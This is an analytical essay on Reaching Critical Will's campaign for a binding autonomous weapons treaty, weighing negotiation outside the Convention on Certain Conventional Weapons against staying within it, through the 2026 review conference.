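# Reaching Critical Will's strategy for an autonomous weapons treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

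## Reaching Critical Will and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Reaching Critical Will is the programme through which the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) works on disarmament. For more than a decade, it has reported on government talks in Geneva about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Reaching Critical Will wants a legally binding ban and argues that the states in favour of one should negotiate it elsewhere, because any single government can block a decision in the CCW.

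The names Ray Acheson and Laura Varella recur on Reaching Critical Will's reports from Geneva. Acheson directs the programme and, according to its *Staff* page, represented WILPF on the steering committee of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons from 2008 to 2024. Acheson therefore has long experience of a campaign whose treaty went ahead without the nuclear powers. The campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Varella, the coordinator, has a background in human rights law and does much of the monitoring.

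WILPF's *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation* lists Reaching Critical Will's work as research, advocacy alongside other civil society groups, and reporting on meetings of governments. The programme reports on CCW meetings in the *CCW Report*, which its *2026 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* page offers to subscribers while the meetings are going on. It also keeps a page for each meeting, with links to statements and documents. It advocates through the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists WILPF among the participants under the campaign's name.

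The programme is both monitor and advocate, often in the same article. In *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, Varella (2026) counted the states willing to start negotiations on the basis of the current draft, and found that they rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March, after a group of African states joined. She also called it essential that governments launch those negotiations in November. The count is useful even to readers who disagree with that appeal, and it would be hard to replace because most of what delegates say has no official record. In 2016 the parties decided to continue keeping summary records only for the final sessions of their main conferences.

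### The weapon and the standard of control

Campaigners and governments describe autonomous weapons in similar terms. In Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025), Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch describes them as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that conducts the talks, works on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the chair revised from session to session, describes such a system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

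They differ over the word "lethal". Varella objected in the 2025 report that it could create a loophole for weapons that damage objects or injure people without killing them.

Most supporters of a treaty want a rule that guarantees meaningful human control, meaning that people must understand, direct and limit each use of force. The phrase was already in use at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in 2014. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* reports that many delegations thought it could help, while others wanted more study. The programme itself saw it as the basis for prohibiting any weapon over which such control is impossible. Governments have never agreed on the wording. A November 2024 draft used "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Varella reported that in March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and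 proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak.

### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty whose weapons prohibitions are in separate protocols, not in its main text. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols. States adopted the first three in 1980, covering mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, and fragments that X-rays cannot detect. They added protocols on blinding laser weapons in 1995 and explosive remnants of war in 2003. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, counted 125 parties to the convention but only 96 to the protocol on explosive remnants.

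The laser protocol matters most for autonomous weapons. Yves Sandoz, a professor of humanitarian law, calls it a rare and perhaps unique case of states prohibiting a weapon before anyone had used it in war, in *Convention of 10 October 1980 on Prohibitions or Restrictions* (2010), which gives the history of each protocol. Campaigners at first hoped to repeat this with autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2016), a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the parties that it would like a pre-emptive ban to be a sixth CCW protocol. The organisation considered a treaty outside the CCW only later.

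The parties meet every year, and roughly every five years they hold a review conference, which can amend the convention and adopt new protocols. The GGE is subordinate to these meetings. It is open to every party, although its name suggests a panel of specialists. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that non-party states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may also attend. The group meets for ten days a year and has only the powers in its mandate, the paragraph in which the parties set its task.

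Before there can be a new protocol, the parties must give the group a mandate that leads towards one, the group must then agree on a report, and a conference must adopt the text. By custom or by rule, a single objection can stop the process at any of these steps.

### Is consensus a written rule?

Sources differ on whether consensus in the CCW is a rule or a custom, and the answer depends on the decision in question. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) says that the CCW operates by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Rosert, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, calls consensus more a tradition than an explicit requirement.

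Article 8 of the convention, which the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004) reproduces in full, governs new protocols. A conference may agree on additional protocols, "which shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The provision does not use the word "consensus", but states adopted the convention without a vote in 1980. For that reason, Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, writing on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011), thought it clear that a new protocol needs consensus.

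Rosert interprets the same history differently. She writes that the delegates of 1980 did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. She cites a 1995 opinion of the UN Office of Legal Affairs that a procedure resulting from such a non-decision does not bind later conferences. If that is right, "the same manner" refers to a procedure that the delegates adopted more or less by accident.

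The rules of procedure do not resolve the matter. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) directs the conference to take decisions "in accordance with Article 8", the article that raised the question in the first place, and the word "consensus" appears nowhere in the document. Several other rules allow the conference to decide a motion immediately or to overrule its president, but do not state the majority required. Caughley inferred that lesser decisions, such as which of two rival drafts to work from, do not require consensus. He added that the states opposed to a strict consensus rule in 1980 had accepted it only because they had few objections to the treaty's contents, and that they did not regard the precedent as binding.

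Rosert proposes that the parties start deciding by a two-thirds vote and, citing Rule 18, thinks a majority could make that change. This argument looks weak because Rule 18 sets only a quorum, the number of states that must take part, and not the number that must agree. A state that values its power to object would presumably object to losing it. The parties had a similar problem in November 2023, when they could not even confirm their existing rules of procedure because they lacked consensus, as they acknowledged in the United Nations' *Final report* (2023).

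The GGE's 2022 and 2023 mandates both explicitly require it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". The parties themselves wrote this rule for the body that has done nearly all the work on autonomous weapons. The consensus requirement for a new protocol comes from the usual reading of an indirectly worded clause, while consensus on other conference decisions is mostly habit.

Prizeman (2026), in a paper for the UN disarmament office, observes that UN disarmament negotiations in general, not only those in the CCW, have traditionally sought consensus whatever the formal rules. Sandoz explains that consensus is attractive because states that have joined it ought to be readier to ratify the result, and because limits on weapons work only if most states accept them. He also records that some states demanded major concessions in return for joining, got them, and then never ratified.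 Acheson (2022) is harsher, describing in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* a forum "where consensus is wielded as veto".

### The talks from 2013 to the mandate of 2023

Autonomous weapons reached the UN in 2013, when Christof Heyns, then its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about them in a report to the Human Rights Council. Within months, on 15 November 2013, the parties to the CCW agreed to a French proposal for an informal meeting of experts to "discuss" questions related to the technology. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) followed the proposal through the week. The meeting took place on 13–16 May 2014, and Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, described it as the first multilateral meeting held on these weapons. Two more followed, in 2015 and 2016.

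In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced the informal meetings with the GGE, which first met in November 2017. According to Digital Watch, its members had proposed four options by 2018: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, and no further legal measures. They did not choose among these, but they did agree on 11 non-binding guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

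The group's next task was to recommend a way forward to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but it reached the conference without any agreed recommendations. Human Rights Watch blamed a few countries for the conference's lack of progress on autonomous and incendiary weapons. Acheson singled out Russia in *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, describing how its delegation repeated "our position has not changed" on the last day while passage after passage was removed from the final document. The parties renewed the GGE, so the talks continued, but without a mandate to negotiate.

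The annual meeting of November 2023 set the mandate for the next three years. Russia opened the meeting's dispute over observers, which include the Red Cross and UN agencies as well as campaigners, by objecting to their participation. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, complained of a convention operating "in the dark". The official report lists WILPF among the participants but does not mention the dispute over observers.

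The new mandate required the GGE to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The parties added the qualification "without prejudging its nature", which left open the possibility that the instrument would not be binding, and also included "other possible measures". They avoided the verb "negotiate". Reaching Critical Will's two roles conflict slightly here. Its 2025 report quotes the mandate but omits both the qualification and the other measures without marking the cut, which makes the task sound closer to treaty-drafting than it was.

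The parties asked for a result by the end of 2025 if possible. The group finished on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its report by consensus, its chair told a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The review conference of 16–20 November 2026 was then to decide the next step.

### Humanitarian disarmament and the three positions

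Reaching Critical Will's alternative draws on humanitarian disarmament, in which willing states and civil society develop treaties that ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people. Human Rights Watch defines the approach's aim as putting the reduction of human suffering from arms above national interests.

The humanitarian half of the idea was already present in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced certain explosive projectiles on the principle that weapons should not aggravate suffering uselessly. Law of that kind mostly restricts how armies use a weapon, whereas disarmament eliminates the weapon itself. Sandoz shows how the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 combined the two. Around a hundred states pursued the treaty after the CCW's amended mines protocol had disappointed them. Its parties agreed never to use or produce antipersonnel mines and to destroy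 their stocks. The practice of humanitarian disarmament, if not the term, largely dates from that treaty.

Governments and campaigners now fall roughly into three groups. Some want willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Article 36, a British organisation in the same coalition as WILPF, suggests they use the UN General Assembly in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). Others want a new instrument only as part of the CCW. Russia and some other states want no new law.

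## The case for negotiating outside the CCW

Reaching Critical Will argues that consensus in the CCW has become a veto, and that most governments already want a treaty. In its view, those governments could write one in a forum where no state has a veto, and the treaty would then make autonomous weapons a political liability even for governments that refuse to join.

Acheson and Varella argue some of these steps much more fully than others. They have criticised consensus for over a decade, and they track the majority meeting by meeting. They rely on the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons to argue that willing states can finish a treaty without the rest. They mostly assume that a treaty on autonomous weapons would affect states outside it, as they believe the earlier bans did. They also assume that governments in favour of a treaty want one enough to negotiate without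 the United States and Russia, though the record since 2023 gives some reason to doubt this.

### Consensus as a veto

Acheson made the same criticism before the talks on autonomous weapons began, in an October 2012 paper about the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that had negotiated nothing for fifteen years. According to *Presentation on Consensus, Political Will, Nuclear Disarmament, and the Conference on Disarmament* (2012), consensus had once encouraged compromise but had come to mean unanimity, which gives every government a veto and usually produces the weakest text that all of them can tolerate. Acheson rejected the defence that the rule protects all states equally, arguing that only the nuclear-armed states were using it as a veto there, at the expense of everyone else's security. A government properly exercises its sovereignty by deciding whether to join a treaty,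 but if it blocks the treaty altogether, it takes that decision away from other governments.

This argument fits awkwardly with the last step of the strategy. A treaty that leaves outside states free to do as they like does little about American or Russian weapons. But if it makes those weapons harder to use or sell, the United States and Russia have some grounds to complain that others are making rules for them. Acheson could answer that stigma is not a legal obligation and that no government has a right to be spared it. That seems correct, but it means states are less free to stay out than the 2012 talk suggests.

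Some diplomats blame the deadlock on a lack of political will rather than on the rules. Acheson called this a false dichotomy, because the blocking governments do lack the will to disarm and the consensus rule lets them impose that on everyone else. Acheson also criticised governments without nuclear weapons that demanded disarmament while defending the rule that prevented it. On this account, a new forum can stop an unwilling government from holding up the others, even though it cannot change that government's mind.

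Acheson brought the argument to the CCW in two 2021 editorials. *Convergence against killer robots* (Acheson, 2021), published in August, contrasted consensus as a process that helps governments bring their views together with consensus as a veto. Israel, Russia and the United States kept praising the 11 guiding principles as a consensus achievement. Acheson argued that the principles recorded only the minimum a handful of governments would accept, and that most participants wanted more.

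As evidence of a majority, the editorial lists 23 individual states and the Non-Aligned Movement, the largest bloc of states at the UN, as calling for negotiations on a binding instrument. But the movement includes India, which Acheson lists among the countries that praised autonomous weapons at length, so its statements are a poor guide to what each member wants. Later counts are more specific. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW parties. So a majority of countries favoured a treaty, but many of them had not yet said they were ready to start negotiating one.

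The second editorial, *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson 2021), appeared during the review conference of December 2021, when delegations were about to accept a GGE mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Nearly all who spoke regretted the mandate's lack of ambition. The United States answered that multilateralism means recognising differences and continuing to work until there is consensus. Acheson called outcomes like this mandate capitulation rather than compromise, because the majority had to accept "something rather than nothing" even when it harmed their interests. Palestine's delegation said such an outcome could do harm because postponing a decision gives weapons developers more time. Austria also doubted that something was better than nothing on such an urgent issue.

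A weak mandate could be worse than none if another two years of discussion kept governments from negotiating elsewhere, but it would do little harm if they would otherwise do nothing. Acheson pointed to the earlier bans as inspiration but named no government prepared to host negotiations.

Events in the GGE support the claim that the veto produces weak texts. According to Varella's *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (2024), the chair presented four versions of the paragraph describing the weapons at the August 2024 session, each significantly weaker than the last. Panama complained that the fourth version dropped references to human intervention that most of the room supported. Two years later, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to the group's final report. Human Rights Watch found that the report had lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations,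 and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The chair had to write a text that every party could accept, so no state needed to cast a formal veto. Even so, Human Rights Watch thought enough remained to begin negotiations.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

Governments have used a vote to get past a veto before, when they adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons. On 28 March 2013, the last day of the UN conference that negotiated the treaty, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected to the text. *The failure of consensus* (Acheson and Fihn, 2013) describes how Mexico first tried to save the treaty without a vote, arguing that the UN has no definition of consensus and so the conference president could still adopt it. Several states agreed, but Russia and Iran objected, and the president ruled that there was no consensus.

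Kenya and eleven other countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States, had prepared a draft resolution to take the text to the General Assembly. Five days after the conference failed, the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and the three votes against came from the governments that had blocked it.

Reaching Critical Will sees the General Assembly's 2013 adoption of the Arms Trade Treaty as showing what a majority can do once it is allowed to vote. But the three states that had blocked the treaty were fairly isolated, and none was a major military power. The United States helped bring the text to the Assembly, while Russia, China and India abstained. On autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia are among the main opponents. Making rules about a weapon over the objections of the countries developing it is much harder than overriding those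 three governments.

The vote also came too late to improve the treaty. Its supporters had already made concessions in the hope of consensus, and Acheson and Fihn write that, as a result, the treaty covered a narrow range of weapons, covered ammunition and parts incompletely, and did not increase transparency. They feared that it could make irresponsible arms sales look legitimate but still wanted the Assembly to adopt it, which suggests that they did not think a weak treaty was worse than none in this case. If the Assembly adopted the GGE's final text in the same way, it would accept the cuts that Russia and the United States obtained. The example therefore supports changing forum before the drafting is done, or reopening the text afterwards.

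Acheson and Fihn overstate their case when they write that the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992 was the last multilateral weapons treaty adopted by consensus within the UN. The CCW's protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war are binding and more recent. They could more fairly say that consensus has produced no new CCW protocol since 2003.

The right to vote also doesn't stop governments from seeking unanimity. *The cost of "consensus"* (Acheson 2014) gives an example from the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where states can always vote. The sponsors of a resolution on women and disarmament removed a reference to gender-based violence from one of its main paragraphs to win everyone's support. A paragraph about the Arms Trade Treaty still went to a recorded vote, with 139 states in favour and 24 abstaining.

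### Police, borders and absent states

Reaching Critical Will would have reasons to look beyond the CCW even if the convention's parties took votes. The CCW deals with armed conflict, but police forces and border guards may also use autonomous weapons. Varella reported that at the August 2024 session, Israel wanted to keep the word "lethal" because covering non-lethal force could bring in law enforcement, which Israel considered outside the CCW's remit. China and India made similar remarks. Amnesty International replied that weapons have often moved from the battlefield to the police, and that states unable to deal with this in the GGE should find a forum where they can.

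Campaigners want human rights law in the treaty because it applies in peacetime as well as war. *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) reports that in 2018 the United States and Russia argued that this law did not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons. The GGE's final report of 2026 covers only international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, adopted in December 2025, affirms in its second paragraph that human rights law applies. When the Assembly voted on that paragraph separately, 147 states supported it, none opposed it and nine abstained. The paragraph is in the preamble and creates no obligations, but the Assembly, which decides by vote, included a point that the GGE left out.

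Many governments are also outside the CCW, which has 128 parties, while the UN has 193 members. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024) describes strong interest in regulation among Caribbean and Pacific states, many of which have no mission in Geneva or have not joined the convention. Non-parties may attend the GGE as observers, so their absence is partly due to a lack of money and staff. Talks in New York, where nearly every government has a mission, would be easier for these states to take part in.

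Varella (2025) explains in *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm* that Russia has objected to observers in the GGE too, refusing to confirm the rules of procedure unless other states accepted restrictions on non-governmental organisations. This delayed the talks and made them less open. Reaching Critical Will has an interest in open talks because it can only report on meetings it can attend.

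### What the treaty should prohibit

In the same article, Varella sets out the treaty Reaching Critical Will wants. It would prohibit autonomous weapon systems that do not allow meaningful human control and those that use sensors to target people. It would also regulate the remaining systems to ensure that people keep meaningful control over them in practice. A weapon that intercepts missiles might be lawful, but one that recognises and attacks human beings would be prohibited however well it performed.

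Acheson objects to weapons that target people partly on moral grounds, and the 2021 editorial cites the Red Cross's view that death by algorithm is dehumanising. Acheson (2025) also develops a practical objection in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them*, drawing on discussions in New York. Amnesty International had told delegations that remote biometric recognition and predictive software are often inaccurate and biased. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research suggested larger and more inclusive datasets as a remedy. Acheson rejected this because it would give armies and police forces even more data about people who had never consented to give it.

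Support for a ban on targeting people is hard to measure. Acheson writes early in the editorial that "several" participants wanted to ban systems that can target human beings or that escape meaningful human control, but later that "most participants" consider a ban on all autonomous weapons that can target people the only solution. The first statement seems safer, because Stop Killer Robots acknowledged in August 2026 that states had not addressed such weapons in the GGE's text and asked them to do so during negotiations. Governments that are ready to negotiate on the basis of that text may therefore not accept this ban, one of the two prohibitions that Reaching Critical Will wants, and a majority vote would help secure it only if most states supported it.

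The programme has also followed smaller gaps in the draft. In January 2026 the text allowed states to develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for work on countermeasures. The chair said he had taken this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants objected, and that one pointed out that the chair had left out that convention's reporting and transparency duties.

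### The turn to the General Assembly

In September 2018, after Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States had blocked anything beyond further discussion, Acheson asked whether campaigners could continue in the CCW or should look to the General Assembly or elsewhere, but did not choose between them. Six years later, Varella called on states to adopt a resolution that year mandating negotiations in the General Assembly, where they could consider all the risks of autonomous weapons and a small group could not block the result.

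By then the Assembly had taken up the subject, in December 2023. It has done so every year since, but states have never used the Assembly to open negotiations. The table lists votes in favour, votes against and abstentions. The First Committee usually votes in early November, and the full Assembly normally follows in December.

| Year | First Committee | General Assembly | What states asked for |
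|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the UN Secretary-General on the views of states and others |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the CCW's elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | That the CCW "advance to negotiations" |

Russia voted against the first resolution because it saw the text as an attempt to undermine the CCW, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Resistance to the second resolution was more effective. Article 36 says the consultations were only two days long because of a concerted push by states that opposed talks outside the CCW. It also found that other governments ranged from cautious to extremely resistant about moving the discussion.

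At least 96 states took part in the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025, which had no decision-making power. Acheson reported that most supported a binding instrument. Many speakers treated the meeting as a complement to the GGE, but Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States objected to any parallel process, and Australia said on behalf of 21 states that work outside the GGE would be a step backwards. The meeting gave more time to policing, borders and discrimination than the GGE had, which was one of its purposes.

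In the next two resolutions, states referred the matter back to the CCW in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes that year's resolution as a call on the CCW to finish its elements. In 2026, states went further and asked the CCW to move to negotiations. Five states voted against the 2026 resolution in committee: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had supported the 2023 resolution, so its position hardened, although a majority of states remained in favour.

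These votes show that well over 150 governments want work on autonomous weapons to continue and that most of them will now vote for negotiations, but not that the same governments would negotiate in New York. The Assembly could have given itself a negotiating mandate by majority vote in any of these years, without facing a veto. It did not because governments in the majority were too cautious. Acheson had made a similar complaint in 2012 about states that demanded disarmament but would not try another route.

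### A softer line in 2025 and 2026

Reaching Critical Will's own demands changed over the same period. In September 2024 it called for an Assembly mandate, but in May 2025 Acheson asked only that states "establish and conclude negotiations", without naming a forum. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the chair's draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) presents this as a highlight of the session and endorses Stop Killer Robots' description of it as a real step forward. *Tech Won't Save Us* (Acheson, 2025), a November editorial on the First Committee, discusses military AI at length but does not repeat the call for an Assembly mandate.

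A particularly unpromising CCW meeting did not revive the argument for negotiating outside the CCW either. On 12 November 2025 the parties met for 31 minutes, skipped their general debate and adopted administrative decisions. In *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, Varella (2025) found it unsurprising that they were struggling to find a chair for the next review conference, given how often some states had used procedure to prevent debate. She still hoped that the GGE would end with a strong recommendation to negotiate. In March 2026 she also appealed for the CCW's own review conference to launch negotiations.

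The organisation had softened its request without changing its view of consensus. The GGE's text had improved and support for it was growing, so the CCW offered more than it had in 2024. The change also made tactical sense, because governments that were reluctant to leave while the GGE still had a mandate might be easier to persuade once that mandate had ended without negotiations. The review conference of November 2026 left open whether any future rules would bind states, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, responded at once in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), calling for the issue to be taken elsewhere.

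Stop Killer Robots, the coalition to which WILPF belongs, told states in August 2026 that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum. It said there was an option between staying in the CCW process and leaving it. If states could not agree on a mandate by consensus, any party could propose a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention. The UN Secretary-General would then ask all the parties for their views, and would have to convene the conference if a majority, meaning at least 65, agreed. States outside the CCW could take part. The 70 parties that Human Rights Watch counted in September would be enough, provided nearly all of them agreed when formally asked. But on the usual reading of Article 8, adopting a protocol would still require consensus, so a single state could block the result.

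## The case for staying in the CCW, and its test in November 2026

Many governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons also want to negotiate it in the CCW. At the preparatory meeting of September 2026, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate and cautioned against moving the subject to another forum. Brazil called the CCW the best path to meaningful rules, but added that the parties could not postpone them indefinitely. The United Nations transcript of the meeting contains most of the arguments for staying. Because South Africa and Brazil share Reaching Critical Will's aim, the group has a harder time answering their preference for the CCW than Russia's.

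### The states that build the weapons

Singapore made the fullest argument about participation. It shared the hope for binding rules but thought a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and operate autonomous weapons stayed out. India and Japan also valued the CCW because the major military powers belong to it. Singapore added that talks among legal, military and technical experts lead to proposals that could work in practice.

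The point about expertise is serious. A rule on human control has to specify what a commander must check before launching a weapon and what an engineer must test before delivering it, and the governments developing these weapons know a great deal about both. They might also follow parts of a rule they helped write, even if they never ratified it.

Acheson's answer, first given about the Conference on Disarmament, is that a government can protect its interests by declining to join a treaty, so it does not need the power to stop everyone else from adopting one. Reaching Critical Will also expects a treaty to influence the states outside it. A simpler reply is that the United States and Russia have taken part in these talks for over a decade and still oppose binding rules. Their agreement would be valuable for the reasons Singapore gives, but those are not reasons to expect it.

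### One process or two

South Korea told the preparatory meeting that fragmented efforts would make the work on norms less coherent, and India warned against parallel mandates and sets of rules. Australia had made a similar point on behalf of 21 states in May 2025. Two forums could define an autonomous weapon system differently, and a government could then choose the definition that excluded its own weapons. Small delegations would also have to send their few experts to both forums.

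Reaching Critical Will replies that a second process would address issues the CCW cannot, such as policing and borders, and would include governments that have never joined the convention. This is a good answer on policing but a weaker one on the definition of the weapon, because any new forum would have to either adopt the GGE's text or contradict it.

Defenders of the CCW can also point to its record. In 1995 its first review conference adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States had been developing such lasers but accepted the protocol and later ratified it, so the CCW has at least once persuaded a major military power to give up a weapon under development. The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war is a second success. Norway recalled that the mandates for those talks provided for expert meetings alongside the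 negotiations, and suggested doing the same again.

The laser precedent applies only partly to autonomous weapons, because armies could give up blinding people and still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. They want to add autonomy to many kinds of weapon, so they would give up more under a prohibition. Reaching Critical Will also doubts that the parties still use consensus as they did then. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, described governments using consensus to block progress on both autonomous and incendiary weapons.

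### Whether new law is needed

Other governments question whether a treaty is needed. Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also said autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that armed force does. Russia accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

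The United States instead wanted the GGE to explain in more detail how existing law applies, and governments to voluntarily exchange information about how they carry out their obligations. India worried that new rules could stigmatise a technology and hinder legitimate research. Israel stressed that the GGE's work did not predetermine the form of any result.

Turkey stated this position in the most precise legal terms in the GGE on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. It would accept the word "must" in the group's report only to refer to obligations that each state already had. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, and did not want the report to bind it indirectly to that treaty's rules. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one.

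The strongest case against new law is that armies must already distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. If a machine does this better than a tired or frightened soldier, banning it will lead to more civilian deaths.

Acheson objects to weapons that target people, however accurate they are. But the claim about saving lives mainly concerns the ban on those weapons. The treaty Varella describes would still allow some autonomous weapons, such as missile interceptors, under human control. A government could accept the humanitarian argument for systems like interceptors and still support most of the treaty.

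Russia's wish to let each state decide how much control is enough is easier to criticise. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the application of international law. States would also have no common legal standard on the most important question here. The Red Cross saw a similar weakness in the GGE's own report, saying that it recalled general rules without turning them into guidance for the people who develop and use the weapons.

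### What the GGE agreed in September

Until September 2026, defenders of the CCW could point to no substantive agreement on autonomous weapons beyond the 11 guiding principles of 2019. The GGE then adopted a set of elements by consensus. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The group's main achievement was a working characterisation of the weapon. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained before the adoption that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous attack mode would therefore seem to count even if its maker sold it mainly as a remotely piloted one. He added that a weapon may fall outside the characterisation if it attacks a particular enemy formation that soldiers have themselves identified. If they give the weapon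 only a category of target, such as tanks, and it chooses which ones to attack, it falls inside.

The elements also require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, call for measures against bias, and affirm that humans cannot transfer accountability to a machine. At the preparatory meeting, delegations named losses beyond those that Human Rights Watch had listed:

- Brazil missed a clear prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which it regards as existing law.
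- Norway missed a requirement for a human to authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets.
- Ireland missed legal reviews of systems after modification.

Austria blamed a few delegations for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States said that the group had run out of time on some issues, including the review of modified systems. Both accounts may be accurate, since late objections use up time. Late changes were also easy to make because the GGE on LAWS had recorded its agreement on each passage of the December 2025 draft as provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any party could therefore reopen a provisionally agreed paragraph in the final week.

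The group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide "by consensus" on future work. Turkey said the qualifications on the endorsement were essential to its agreement. Even so, Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Norway considered the weakened text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Ireland said a majority of the parties had called for negotiations in the CCW, through statements by Algeria for the African parties and by Brazil for 47 states.

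### From a protocol to an instrument

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a sixth CCW protocol. An expert group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) predicted that the United States and Russia would seek voluntary measures, a consensus rule that gives each a veto, and no firm deadline. He supports a treaty and publishes through Lex International, an advocacy group.

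The review conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the parties continued informally, as they had in November 2024 after a similar dispute. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR.

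By then supporters had a proposal to finish a binding protocol by 2028, a year later than the seven states had asked for. A clear majority backed it early in the week, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the successive drafts in the most detail.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
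| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
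| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

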